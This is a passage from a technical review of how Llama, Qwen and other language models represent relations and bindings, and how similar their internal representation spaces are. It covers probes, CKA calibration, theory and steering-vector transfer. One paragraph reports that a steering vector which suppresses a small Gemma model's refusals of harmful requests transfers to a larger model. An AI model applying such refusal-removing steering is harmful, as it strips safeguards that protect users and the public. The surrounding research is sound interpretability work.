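The probes' shared weakness is more informative. When Diera and Scherp reversed the two words in each pair and swapped the labels to match, accuracy fell in every model, by 7 to 9 points on hypernym pairs and 24 to 29 points on hyponym pairs. The probes had therefore learned something other than the direction of the relation, and they had learned much the same thing across three model families.

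They also injected and deleted features, which had much larger effects in Llama than in the other two models. But they chose the features by their weight in the probe and measured the effect on that probe's decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features affect the models' answers.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) compares LLaMA, ModernBERT (which reads text in both directions) and LLaDA (which generates text by filling in masked words in any order). All three have a clear geometry for hypernymy, hyponymy and part-whole relations, but not for synonymy. On antonymy, a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector beats all three, which is the opposite of the previous comparison's result.

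The choice of measure could explain the conflict. Diera and Scherp found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs had almost the same cosine similarity in Llama, even though a trained probe separated them well. A study of the overall arrangement of word representations can therefore miss a relation that a probe detects easily.

The three models in *Relation Geometry* also differ in how they represent direct hypernymy and hyponymy. LLaMA relies more on the words themselves, while ModernBERT and LLaDA rely more on context. The study suggests that the training objective may be the reason. That would be a reason to expect Llama and Qwen, which are both trained to predict the next word, to agree with each other but not with models trained on other objectives.

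### Hierarchies in Llama 3 and Qwen3

The most direct comparison of Llama and Qwen comes from Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied chains such as Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia in five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear relational embedding and inverted it to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They trained on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on others, such as Asia and Africa.

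The table shows their results averaged over the five domains. An edit counts as successful if it makes the new parent more probable than the original.

| Model | Accuracy, sentence prompts | Successful edits, sentence prompts | Successful edits, multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
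| Qwen3 14B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Decoding works about equally well in the two families, but edits look weaker in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues infer from the multiple-choice results that the representations behind its answers may not be linear. Their results with sentence prompts weaken this inference. For organisms, switching from multiple-choice questions to plain sentences ("... is a ...") raised the success rate in Qwen3 14B from 0.12 to 0.47, and a change of prompt is unlikely to make a nonlinear representation linear. Qwen3 14B still has the lowest rate with either prompt, so some difference remains.

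The inverse also worked best with a similar share of each model's activation space, 4% to 5%. That was 128 dimensions in the smaller Llama model, 160 in the larger one, 192 in Qwen3 8B and 256 in Qwen3 14B, far more than the two dimensions of the plane that Dai and colleagues used for bindings in a text.

Directions from one domain often still classified items in another, but edits using them mostly failed. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace but that the hierarchies have a similar shape. They measured shape by tracking how clusters and loops form as points farther and farther apart are connected. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference in shape was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text.

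The baseline may exaggerate this contrast because the measure depends on distances, and the hierarchical points are processed vectors of length 1, while the nouns are activations taken directly from the model. Sakata and colleagues also compared domains within one model. They did not compare the shape of a hierarchy in Llama with its shape in Qwen, although both models have a point for nearly every concept.

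### Which relation is the model recalling?

In work on linear relational embeddings, the researcher already knows the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) tests whether a linear probe can identify the relation just before the model writes the second entity. The model received a sentence with the names blanked out, then filled in the blanks. The probe used selected numbers from each attention head's contribution to the activation.

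With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, accuracy was 90% to 91% in three Llama 3 models and 90% in Qwen3-4B. With 16 relations, the average F1 score was 68% to 72% in the Llama models and 67% in Qwen.

Scores for individual relations agree closely across the four models. In all four, the easiest relation was a star's constellation, at about 99%, and the four hardest were mother, child, spouse and "part of", at 27% to 48%. The rank correlation over the 16 relations, computed from the published scores, is 0.97 between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. It is also 0.97 between the largest and smallest Llama models, so on this measure changing the model family makes no more difference than changing the model size.

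However, the sentences could produce the same ranking in any competent model. A sentence about a family often mentions a spouse, a mother and a child together, which makes the three relations easy to confuse, while sentences about constellations are rarely ambiguous in this way. Popovič and Färber checked whether the probe relied on typical words and found strong signs of this in only 5% to 8% of the errors. Their check covers shortcuts by the probe, but not differences in difficulty between sentences. A classifier given only the text would show how much of the ranking comes from the data.

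### Predicting linearity without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues propose that linearity depends less on the relation than on what a subject brings to mind. For each subject they used the neutral prompt "... is known for", and computed

average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the activations of other subjects of the same type. Converted to words, the result shows what the model associates with Russia but not with Spain or Italy, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". They then checked how highly this list ranks the model's answer to a specific question, such as the capital. If the answer is already near the top, the relation should be easy to decode linearly.

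Across 28 relations in OLMo 3, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation was also positive in the other six models tested: 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.66 in Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, 0.55 in Qwen3.8 27B, 0.50 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.43 in GPT-J. None of the seven was a Llama model.

The Qwen3 8B result is fragile. The correlation was 0.34 with the original prompt and reached 0.66 only after a line break was added at the start. A simpler method, which converts the subject's activation directly to words, did better in this model, at 0.79. In every model, the prediction applies to relations on average and is of little use for single facts. In OLMo 3, it also fails at the extremes. A first name's gender is easier to decode than predicted because there are only two possible answers, while parents and CEOs are harder because there are hundreds.

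Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of the formula specifies the relation, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. In OLMo 3, the "capital" formula gave the right capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 right capitals when they replaced its matrix with the one from the "largest city" formula, but its offset alone gave none. So the offset seems to specify the relation, and the matrix brings out what the model associates with the country. When they put the "capital" matrix in the "largest city" formula, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8, so the matrices are not fully interchangeable.

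### Training frequency

If linearity depends on associations with the subject, the training text should help explain it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that linear relational embeddings are more faithful for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data.

OLMo's training data are public, so Rohweder and colleagues could count the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. Across the 28 relations, these counts had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. The correlation was slightly higher for the frequency of the object alone (0.57) and weak for the frequency of the subject alone (0.14). Frequency therefore explains part of the variation, but less than the associations do. The two explanations are compatible, since a model probably associates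 Paris with France because so many documents mention both.

The effect may also appear within a single relation. The "capital" formula worked for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. This is weak evidence because there are so few countries.

If the same facts are common or rare in two models' training data, the models would represent the same relations linearly, even if they were trained on different documents and were alike in no other way. Suppose a relation becomes linear once its typical subject and object appear together in 1,000 documents. If countries and their capitals appear together in 100,000 documents in one developer's data and 50,000 in another's, the relation will be linear in both models. If companies and their CEOs appear together in only 20 and 50, that relation will be linear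 in neither.

The models should then disagree about relations near the threshold. If countries and their currencies appear together in 600 documents in one model's training data and 2,000 in the other's, only the second model will have a linear relation. The models should also disagree more on subjects that one developer has much more text about. If Qwen's training data contain more about Chinese companies and towns than Llama's, a relation such as "headquarters of" could be linear for Chinese companies in Qwen but not in Llama. The reverse could be true for subjects that Llama's data cover better.

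*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if several models give exactly the same next-token probabilities, a relation is linear either in all of them or in none. Llama and Qwen don't give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But it means that two models could also have the same linear relations simply because they have learned to predict the same text equally well.

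Researchers can't test the frequency account on Llama and Qwen while Meta and Alibaba keep the training data private. They could test it on OLMo 3 and Pythia, which have public training data and are among Rohweder and colleagues' seven models. If frequency is the cause, then when a relation is linear in only one of these two models, its subjects and objects should occur together much more often in that model's data than in the other's.

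## Similarity between whole representation spaces

The studies in earlier sections start from a label, such as an entity index or a country's capital, and look for it in each model. Other studies use no labels and instead run two models on the same inputs and measure how similar their complete sets of activations are. If Llama and Qwen arranged everything in the same way, that would include bindings and discourse relations, so there would be no need to test each one separately.

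### Three measures on four cities

Let X be a table of model A's activations, with one row for each input, and Y the corresponding table for model B. Every column has an average of zero. The most common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is close to its maximum of 1 when the pairs of inputs with large dot products in one model also have large dot products in the other. It stays the same if a researcher rotates either model's activations or multiplies them all by one number.

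Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie close together:

overlap = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in model A, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set in model B. A distortion of any size has no effect on the overlap if it leaves these sets unchanged.

The third method fits a linear map from one model to the other,

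h_B ≈ M h_A + p

and reports its R². This can be 1 even if the map stretches some directions and shrinks others, or if A's activations contain a great deal that B's lack. As with a probe, only the R² on held-out inputs is informative.

The four cities from the two-person text show how much the three measures can disagree. Suppose model A places the cities at the corners of a rectangle, with the two people 1.0 apart and the two relations 1.1 apart. Berlin's nearest neighbour is then Perm, the other man's home. The table compares A with three other models, using k = 1 and computing R² on the four cities themselves:

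| Model | Arrangement of the cities | CKA with A | Overlap with A | R² of a map from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | People 1.1 apart, relations 1.0 apart | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| C | People 1.0 apart, relations 10 apart | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| D | All four cities equally far apart | 0.81 | Undefined | 0.67 |

B is almost the same rectangle as A, but every city has a different nearest neighbour. C is badly stretched, but its distances are in the same order as A's. D needs three dimensions because each city has its own direction, and a map from a flat rectangle can't produce the third. A map in the other direction, from D to A, would have an R² of 1. CKA ranks D above C, even though C, unlike D, is a grid like A.

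### How width and depth inflate the scores

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. Their main evidence was that more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models on pairs of images and captions. The trend was very weak when they measured similarity with CKA instead.

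*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider and deeper models can get higher scores without being more similar. Width matters because even unrelated activations have a CKA above 0. Each entry of XᵀY differs slightly from zero by chance, and the formula sums the squares of these errors. For unrelated random vectors of length d, CKA over n inputs is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 for d = 512 and 0.80 for d = 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer effective directions, so their chance level is lower, but still above zero.

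The number of layers matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, that would be the highest of 1,152 scores. Even if all the scores were due to chance, the highest would tend to rise with the number of comparisons.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each activation in A is paired with a random one in B, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times (200 in their synthetic tests) and take the value that only 5% of the scores exceed as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

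(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

Calibration turns a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 into a score of 0.25. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the calibration applies the same shuffle to all layers and recomputes the maximum for each shuffle. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove the inflation caused by selecting the highest score.

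They then repeated the 2024 comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, with three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and five of vision models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ranking by performance:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Closeness after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
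| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The neighbour overlap remains after calibration partly because its chance level, k/(n − 1), is the same for every model. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that level is only about 0.01, so calibration removes little. The overlap also doesn't require distances to match. A version of CKA that emphasizes short distances showed no similarity after calibration, which suggests that the same inputs are close together in different models, but not equally close. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods. Their tests compare language models with image and video models, so they don't measure how similar Llama is to Qwen.

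### Is global convergence really absent?

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. They give the chance level for a pair of layers as

chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two layers' activations vary. The threshold for a maximum over layers should be close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if a different pair has the highest score. Suppose a small model has a maximum of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.65 with a threshold of 0.45. The larger model has the higher raw score, but calibration gives it 0.36 and the smaller model 0.43.

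In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. But when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign after calibration. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question.

Neighbour overlap depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, but ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001%, so overlap on the larger set requires agreement on much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale. In their tests with sentence encoders, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

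They also proved that networks trained with different objectives can agree on which inputs are neighbours but disagree on the distances between them. In a simplified setting, two networks learn the same similarities between inputs through different contrastive objectives, which pull related inputs together and push others apart. With enough data, a squared distance of D in one network becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant. This function increases with D, so both networks have the same neighbours, but it flattens at long distances, which lowers CKA. Several of the theory's predictions failed for networks outside its assumptions. Llama and Qwen are both trained to predict the next token, so the same pattern between them would need another explanation.

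### Two explanations for shared neighbourhoods

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, attribute shared neighbourhoods to the hierarchical structure of language. They built pairs of artificial languages that generate sentences from a tree of rules. The languages in each pair share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but differ in their words and lower rules. Two sentences are translations of each other if they have the same upper tree.

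The best way to predict the next token in such a language is to work out the tree from the bottom up and then go back down to the next word, so the shared part of the computation comes in the middle. In eight-layer transformers that Doshi and colleagues trained on these languages, the representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, and less similar when the languages differed at more levels of rules. The same was true between two networks that had each learned only one of the languages. In OLMo 3 7B, similarity between English and Polish also peaked in the middle layers.

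These results concern similarity, meaning that inputs have similar neighbours in both representation spaces. Doshi and colleagues use "alignment" only when two languages share the same directions, so that a probe for one works on the other without refitting. Within a single network, alignment appeared only when the training data had enough sentences mixing the two languages. On this account, separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen could have similar neighbourhoods even if a probe from one didn't work directly on the other.

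Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, published in May, offer a more directly linear explanation. They describe an activation as

h = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

where z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes an object has, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by the corresponding weight in m. Each column of A is the direction for one attribute. Only z is the same for all models. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the dot product of two activations is roughly the sum, over the attributes they share, of the products of their weights.

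Paris and Berlin are both European capitals, while a trumpet is neither European nor a capital. Any model with positive weights for these two attributes will place Paris nearer to Berlin than to the trumpet, but the distances depend on the weights. Two models can therefore have the same close neighbours but different overall geometry.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The sparse features were often more similar across models of text and images than the original activations. Subtracting each model's average activation and normalizing also increased similarity. Large language models and text-embedding models represented common English words more similarly than rare ones. The results fit an error proportional to 1/√frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have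 a tenth of the error. This is consistent with the earlier finding that relations are more linear when their subjects and objects often occur together in the training text.

However, Berlin is a capital in every text, but it is where Jose lives in only some. A model could treat belonging to the second pair as one more attribute, but the experiments don't test attributes that a text assigns temporarily.

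### When identical predictions require the same structure

A separate body of theory asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have the same internal structure. A language model computes the probability of the next token y after a text x from a dot product:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the final-layer activation and g(y) is a vector for the token. If y₀ is a fixed comparison token, then

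log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models give identical probabilities, these dot products are also identical. If the models also have the same width, and their activations and token vectors vary in every direction, then f_A(x) = M f_B(x) for every text x, where M is a single invertible matrix. *All or None* extends this result to models with different widths, where only the parts of the activations and token vectors that affect the predictions need to match in this way.

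The theorem then covers relations that a question adds to a text. A model represents such a relation linearly if

f(text + question) = W f(text) + b

in the part of the space that matters for the answer, with the same W and b for every text. For example, one W and b would turn the activation after any sentence into the activation after the same sentence followed by "What language is this?" A linear change of coordinates can't make this relationship nonlinear, so under the theorem's conditions it holds in all models with the same predictions or in none.

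Llama and Qwen don't meet these conditions:

| Condition | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|
| Identical probabilities for every text and token | Their probabilities differ |
| The same vocabulary | Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Qwen3 about 152,000 |
| The property lies in the part of the final activation that affects predictions | Unknown for most properties, and many binding experiments use earlier layers |

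*All or None* conjectures that a version of the theorem might hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share. But equal predictions wouldn't fully explain what researchers observe. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in plots based on principal components. The theorem guarantees that models with equal predictions share this property only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Large distortions elsewhere wouldn't change the predictions, but they could hide the pattern in such plots. They usually don't, which suggests that the training method or the model's design favours simpler arrangements.

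### Close predictions are not enough

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the theorem need not hold even approximately for two models whose predictions differ by only a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Llama and Qwen could therefore make similar predictions by this measure without having similar representations.

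KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that both models assign low probability. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of 0.999 as the capital of France, but one makes "Lyon" 999 times as likely as "banana" and the other reverses that ratio. If these are the only three options, the KL divergence is only 0.007. But the log ratio of "Lyon" to "banana", which constrains the geometry in the formula above, is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other.

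Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle. They kept the activations f(x) fixed and made the token vectors g(y) longer, so that both models became more confident:

| Length of the token vectors | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The average canonical correlation is 1 when an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. Here it stayed near 0 even as the predictions became almost identical.

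They also trained an image classifier twice, with two-dimensional representations. Images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships in one run, and between those of cars and horses in the other. The average canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55, although the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. This shows that models can perform equally well with different representations, but the two models' predictions were not nearly identical, as the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room to separate ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

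Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between predictions, which gives unlikely tokens their due weight. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, which can be at most 1, is no more than 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0001. The result applies to the final layer and assumes that the models have equal widths. Extending it to earlier layers, where many of the binding experiments took place, is an open problem.

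### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

If theory can't guarantee that two models share a direction, researchers can fit a map and test it. Probes and steering vectors need different maps. A probe w from model A can read an activation from model B once a map M_BA has converted it to A's coordinates:

w · (M_BA h_B) = (M_BAᵀ w) · h_B

The probe's weights in B are therefore M_BAᵀ w. A steering vector v is mapped from A to B, so it becomes M_AB v. If the map is a rotation, both formulas rotate a direction in the same way. But if B stretches a direction tenfold, a steering vector along it must be ten times longer, and the probe's weight on it must be ten times smaller.

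*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposed that an affine map connects the representation spaces of models that share a tokenizer and training data. The study tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It fitted the maps on ten million tokens of ordinary text for the base models, and on a mixture of ordinary text and chat data for the instruction-tuned ones. A vector that stops the small model from refusing harmful requests, when mapped to the large model, had about the same effect as the large model's own vector, in a test of 15 responses at each steering strength. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the large model's answers under transferred vectors were also highly correlated with its answers under its own vectors.

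They add the map's constant p to every steering vector. This is questionable because a steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so p should cancel out.

Bello and colleagues' evidence for a shared set of underlying features is also weak. They regressed 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features of the smaller model on 16,384 features of the larger model, which have 3,584 coordinates each. The error was about 114, much smaller than for random matrices. But if every feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the matrix of the smaller model's features has a norm of √16,384 = 128. Even if the two models' features were unrelated, the error would be about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) = 113. The random matrices may have given a larger error only because their entries were larger.

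Bello and colleagues leave transfer between families as an open question because the families use different tokenizers. They add that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues relied mainly on a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successfully steering Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, but this too is transfer within a family.

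*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes across model families without a map between their representation spaces. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe trained on one runs on the other unchanged. On trivia questions, these transferred probes had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.48, about the level of guessing, compared with 0.97 on their own model. The average rose to 0.94 when the researchers described each activation by its relation to the same model's activations on 300 reference inputs. This would be expected if the two models have similar geometry in unrelated coordinates.

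Sadeghi and Becker report the most detailed results for Llama and Qwen, using maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They transferred a series of directions that runs from a probe to the plain difference between two class averages. Near the probe end, transferred probes kept about 80% to 100% of the target model's own above-chance performance. The plain difference failed to transfer whenever Gemma was involved.

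Steering also depended on the direction of transfer. At one intermediate setting, truthfulness vectors from Qwen worked almost as well in LLaMA as LLaMA's own. Vectors from LLaMA had only 40% to 50% of the effect of the model's own vectors in Qwen, as did vectors from either LLaMA or Qwen in Gemma. A single similarity score such as CKA can't show this difference between LLaMA and Qwen because it is the same in both directions.

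Choosing the wrong layers could also make transfer look worse than it is. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lets the map combine several layers of each model. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's probes mostly had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.6 to 0.73 on features from other models.

### Whole spaces and small subspaces

None of these studies transferred a binding or a discourse relation, and high overall similarity can't replace such a test. Suppose the activations of two models vary equally along 100 directions. If 98 of them match, but the two that carry the entity and relation indices in one model have no counterpart in the other, CKA and the R² of a linear map are both 0.98, given enough inputs. If only those two directions match and the other 98 are unrelated, both scores are 0.02, even though the models share exactly the plane that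 carries the indices.

Averaging a text's activations over all its tokens, a common step that Gröger and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues both use, can remove bindings altogether. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the activation at a city is the sum of a part for the city and a part that labels its pair. If Sean and Jose exchange homes, Perm gets the second pair's label and Berlin the first's, but the sum over the two cities does not change. The two texts therefore have identical averages as far as these labels are concerned, so two models could agree perfectly on the averages whether or not they represent bindings in the same way.

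Comparing only the relevant activations, such as the twelve cell averages of the grid of entities and relations, would avoid this problem. But with so few points in 4,096 dimensions, raw CKA would be almost useless. If the twelve cells had unrelated directions in each model, the distances between cells would be about equal in both models, and CKA would be close to 1. Shuffling the cells of one model would reveal this, because the score would barely change.

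A good map between two spaces doesn't guarantee that their individual features match. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained sparse autoencoders either to translate between two representation spaces or to use matching features in both. Autoencoders that did well at one task did not reliably do well at the other, although the two tasks have the same solution when everything is linear.

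The most direct test would be to fit a map from Llama's activations to Qwen's on ordinary text, use it to convert Llama's entity direction into a direction in Qwen, and shift Qwen's activation for "Berlin" along that direction. Qwen's own entity direction would give the largest effect to expect, and a map fitted on mismatched texts would give the effect expected by chance. If the converted direction failed, the researcher would still need to check whether the map predicts Qwen's activations well on the two-person texts. A map fitted on text with few sentences about who lives where could fail even if both models use the same plane.

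## How independent Llama and Qwen are

If Llama's entity direction worked in Qwen after mapping, the two models would share it. But Llama 3 and Qwen3 have a lot else in common, so they could share the direction for some reason other than a general property of language models. Agreement between models with less in common would be stronger evidence of such a property.

### Two training pipelines

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's models, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's. The table compares the two models that have the grid of entities and relations with Pythia-6.9B, which has the order code. The Pythia column comes from EleutherAI's published descriptions.

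| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| Numbers in an activation | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Position encoding | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's numbers |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 tokens | 151,669 tokens | About 50,000 tokens |
| Training text | About 15 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens | About 0.3 trillion tokens |
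| Is the training text public? | No | No | Yes |

Llama 3 and Qwen3 have nearly the same design. In both, the 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, and the feed-forward layers use the same activation function. Qwen3 also normalizes its queries and keys, and its rotary encoding rotates more slowly. Pythia differs more. Each of its heads has its own keys and values, and the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel rather than in sequence.

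The tokenizers are also related. Meta took 100,000 of Llama 3's tokens from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) traces these tokens to GPT-3.5's vocabulary, to which Meta added 27,744 rules for merging characters into tokens. Alibaba started from the same vocabulary when it built Qwen's tokenizer in 2023, and Qwen3 still uses that tokenizer. Llama 3 and Qwen3 therefore split most English text in the same places.

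Meta says its training text is roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text. Alibaba lists similar subjects and 119 languages, but gives no proportions. Neither company has released the text or a list of the websites it came from, so outsiders can't count the documents the two collections share.

Meta had an earlier model, Llama 2, judge the quality of sample web pages, then trained small classifiers on those judgments to filter the rest. Alibaba instead had its earlier Qwen2.5 models clean up trillions of tokens of text from PDFs and write trillions more, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. "Trillions" means at least two trillion in each case, so earlier Qwen models wrote or rewrote at least a ninth of Qwen3's training text.

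After this pretraining, both companies trained the models to follow instructions. Meta did so in six rounds, mostly on text that models had generated. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a larger model, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, first by training it on the larger model's answers and then by training it to match the larger model's token probabilities. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B were trained to imitate the same larger models, so the same result in all three sizes should not be counted as three independent results. Results from different Llama models are not fully independent either, because Meta used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to train Llama 3.2 3B.

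### Shared documents and text from other models

Overlapping web text, the most obvious rival explanation, only weakly explains similarities in how Llama and Qwen represent bindings, because those bindings exist only in the test texts. Shared documents could only give both models the same general ways of processing such texts, and other documents of the same kind would probably do that too. Overlap matters more for facts learned in training, since relations tend to be more linear when their subjects and objects often occur together in the training text. Training two models on separate halves of a collection, with no documents in common, would isolate the effect of overlap.

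Pythia does not fully avoid the overlap. Its training text, the Pile, includes Common Crawl web pages, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and text from GitHub and Stack Exchange. According to *Data Mixture Inference*, Meta reported using all of these kinds of text for the first LLaMA.

Text from other models could also make Llama and Qwen alike. Llama 3's training text runs to the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and Qwen3's is probably more recent. If both training sets contain many pages written by ChatGPT, both models learned partly from its output. Training a model on another model's text makes their predictions more similar, and may make their representations more similar too.

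Pythia is useful here because it was trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI assembled in 2020, before chatbot-written text was common. Pythia and the first LLaMA models both mark pairs with binding vectors, and Pythia-6.9B has the ordering direction, so models don't need to train on text from the same chatbot to develop either one. There is no such evidence for the grid. Fitting it on Pythia-6.9B would test this with little compute, as long as that model can keep twelve attributes apart.

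Instruction training could also produce agreement, because Dai and colleagues used instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. But the order code also appears in models without this training, including Llama2-7B. Prakash and colleagues also found in 2024 that fine-tuned versions of a Llama model mostly keep the original model's circuit for tracking entities. The grid probably exists before instruction training too. Meta and Alibaba release their models with and without this training, so researchers could check by running the same stories through both versions.

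### What an untrained transformer already contains

Some structure appears in a network's activations before training. Llama, Qwen and Pythia all use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Haviv, Ram and colleagues found that models trained without position encodings still learn where each token is (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022). They suggest that these models infer how many tokens come before the current one.

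Training isn't even necessary. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, froze a transformer with random weights and no position encoding, fed it random vectors, and trained a small network to predict each token's position from the activations. It did much better than always guessing the middle of the sequence. In an untrained transformer, attention spreads almost evenly over the available tokens, so the output at position m is roughly an average of m random vectors. Averages of more vectors vary less:

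variance at position m ≈ d²σ⁴ / m

Here d is the width of the network and σ is the standard deviation of its random weights. The variance at token 100 is a tenth of the variance at token 10.

A linear probe could hardly use this signal, because the average activation is about zero at every position. The small network that Chi and colleagues trained was nonlinear. But nearby tokens also become similar, because token 20 averages 20 vectors and token 21 averages the same 20 plus one more. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens is also the more similar one. In untrained transformers, the nearer token was more similar in 47% to 49% of pairs before the first layer and in 97% to 99% after it.

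Real text can turn this averaging into a linear code, because the same words recur in every text. Suppose an untrained network gives each word a random vector and averages all the tokens so far. Random vectors with 4,096 numbers are nearly at right angles, so a linear probe can read off each word's share of the average. In the two-person text, with one token for each word and full stop and one to mark the beginning, two such quantities are:

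| City | Tokens so far | Share of full stops | Share of "born" minus share of "lives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 6 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Perm | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Berlin | 20 | 0.050 | 0 |

A linear fit on these two columns has an R² of 0.98 for the entity index and 0.87 for the relation index. The fit would carry over to texts with other names and cities, since "born" and "lives" stay in the same positions. An untrained network could therefore produce something close to the grid on a fixed template.

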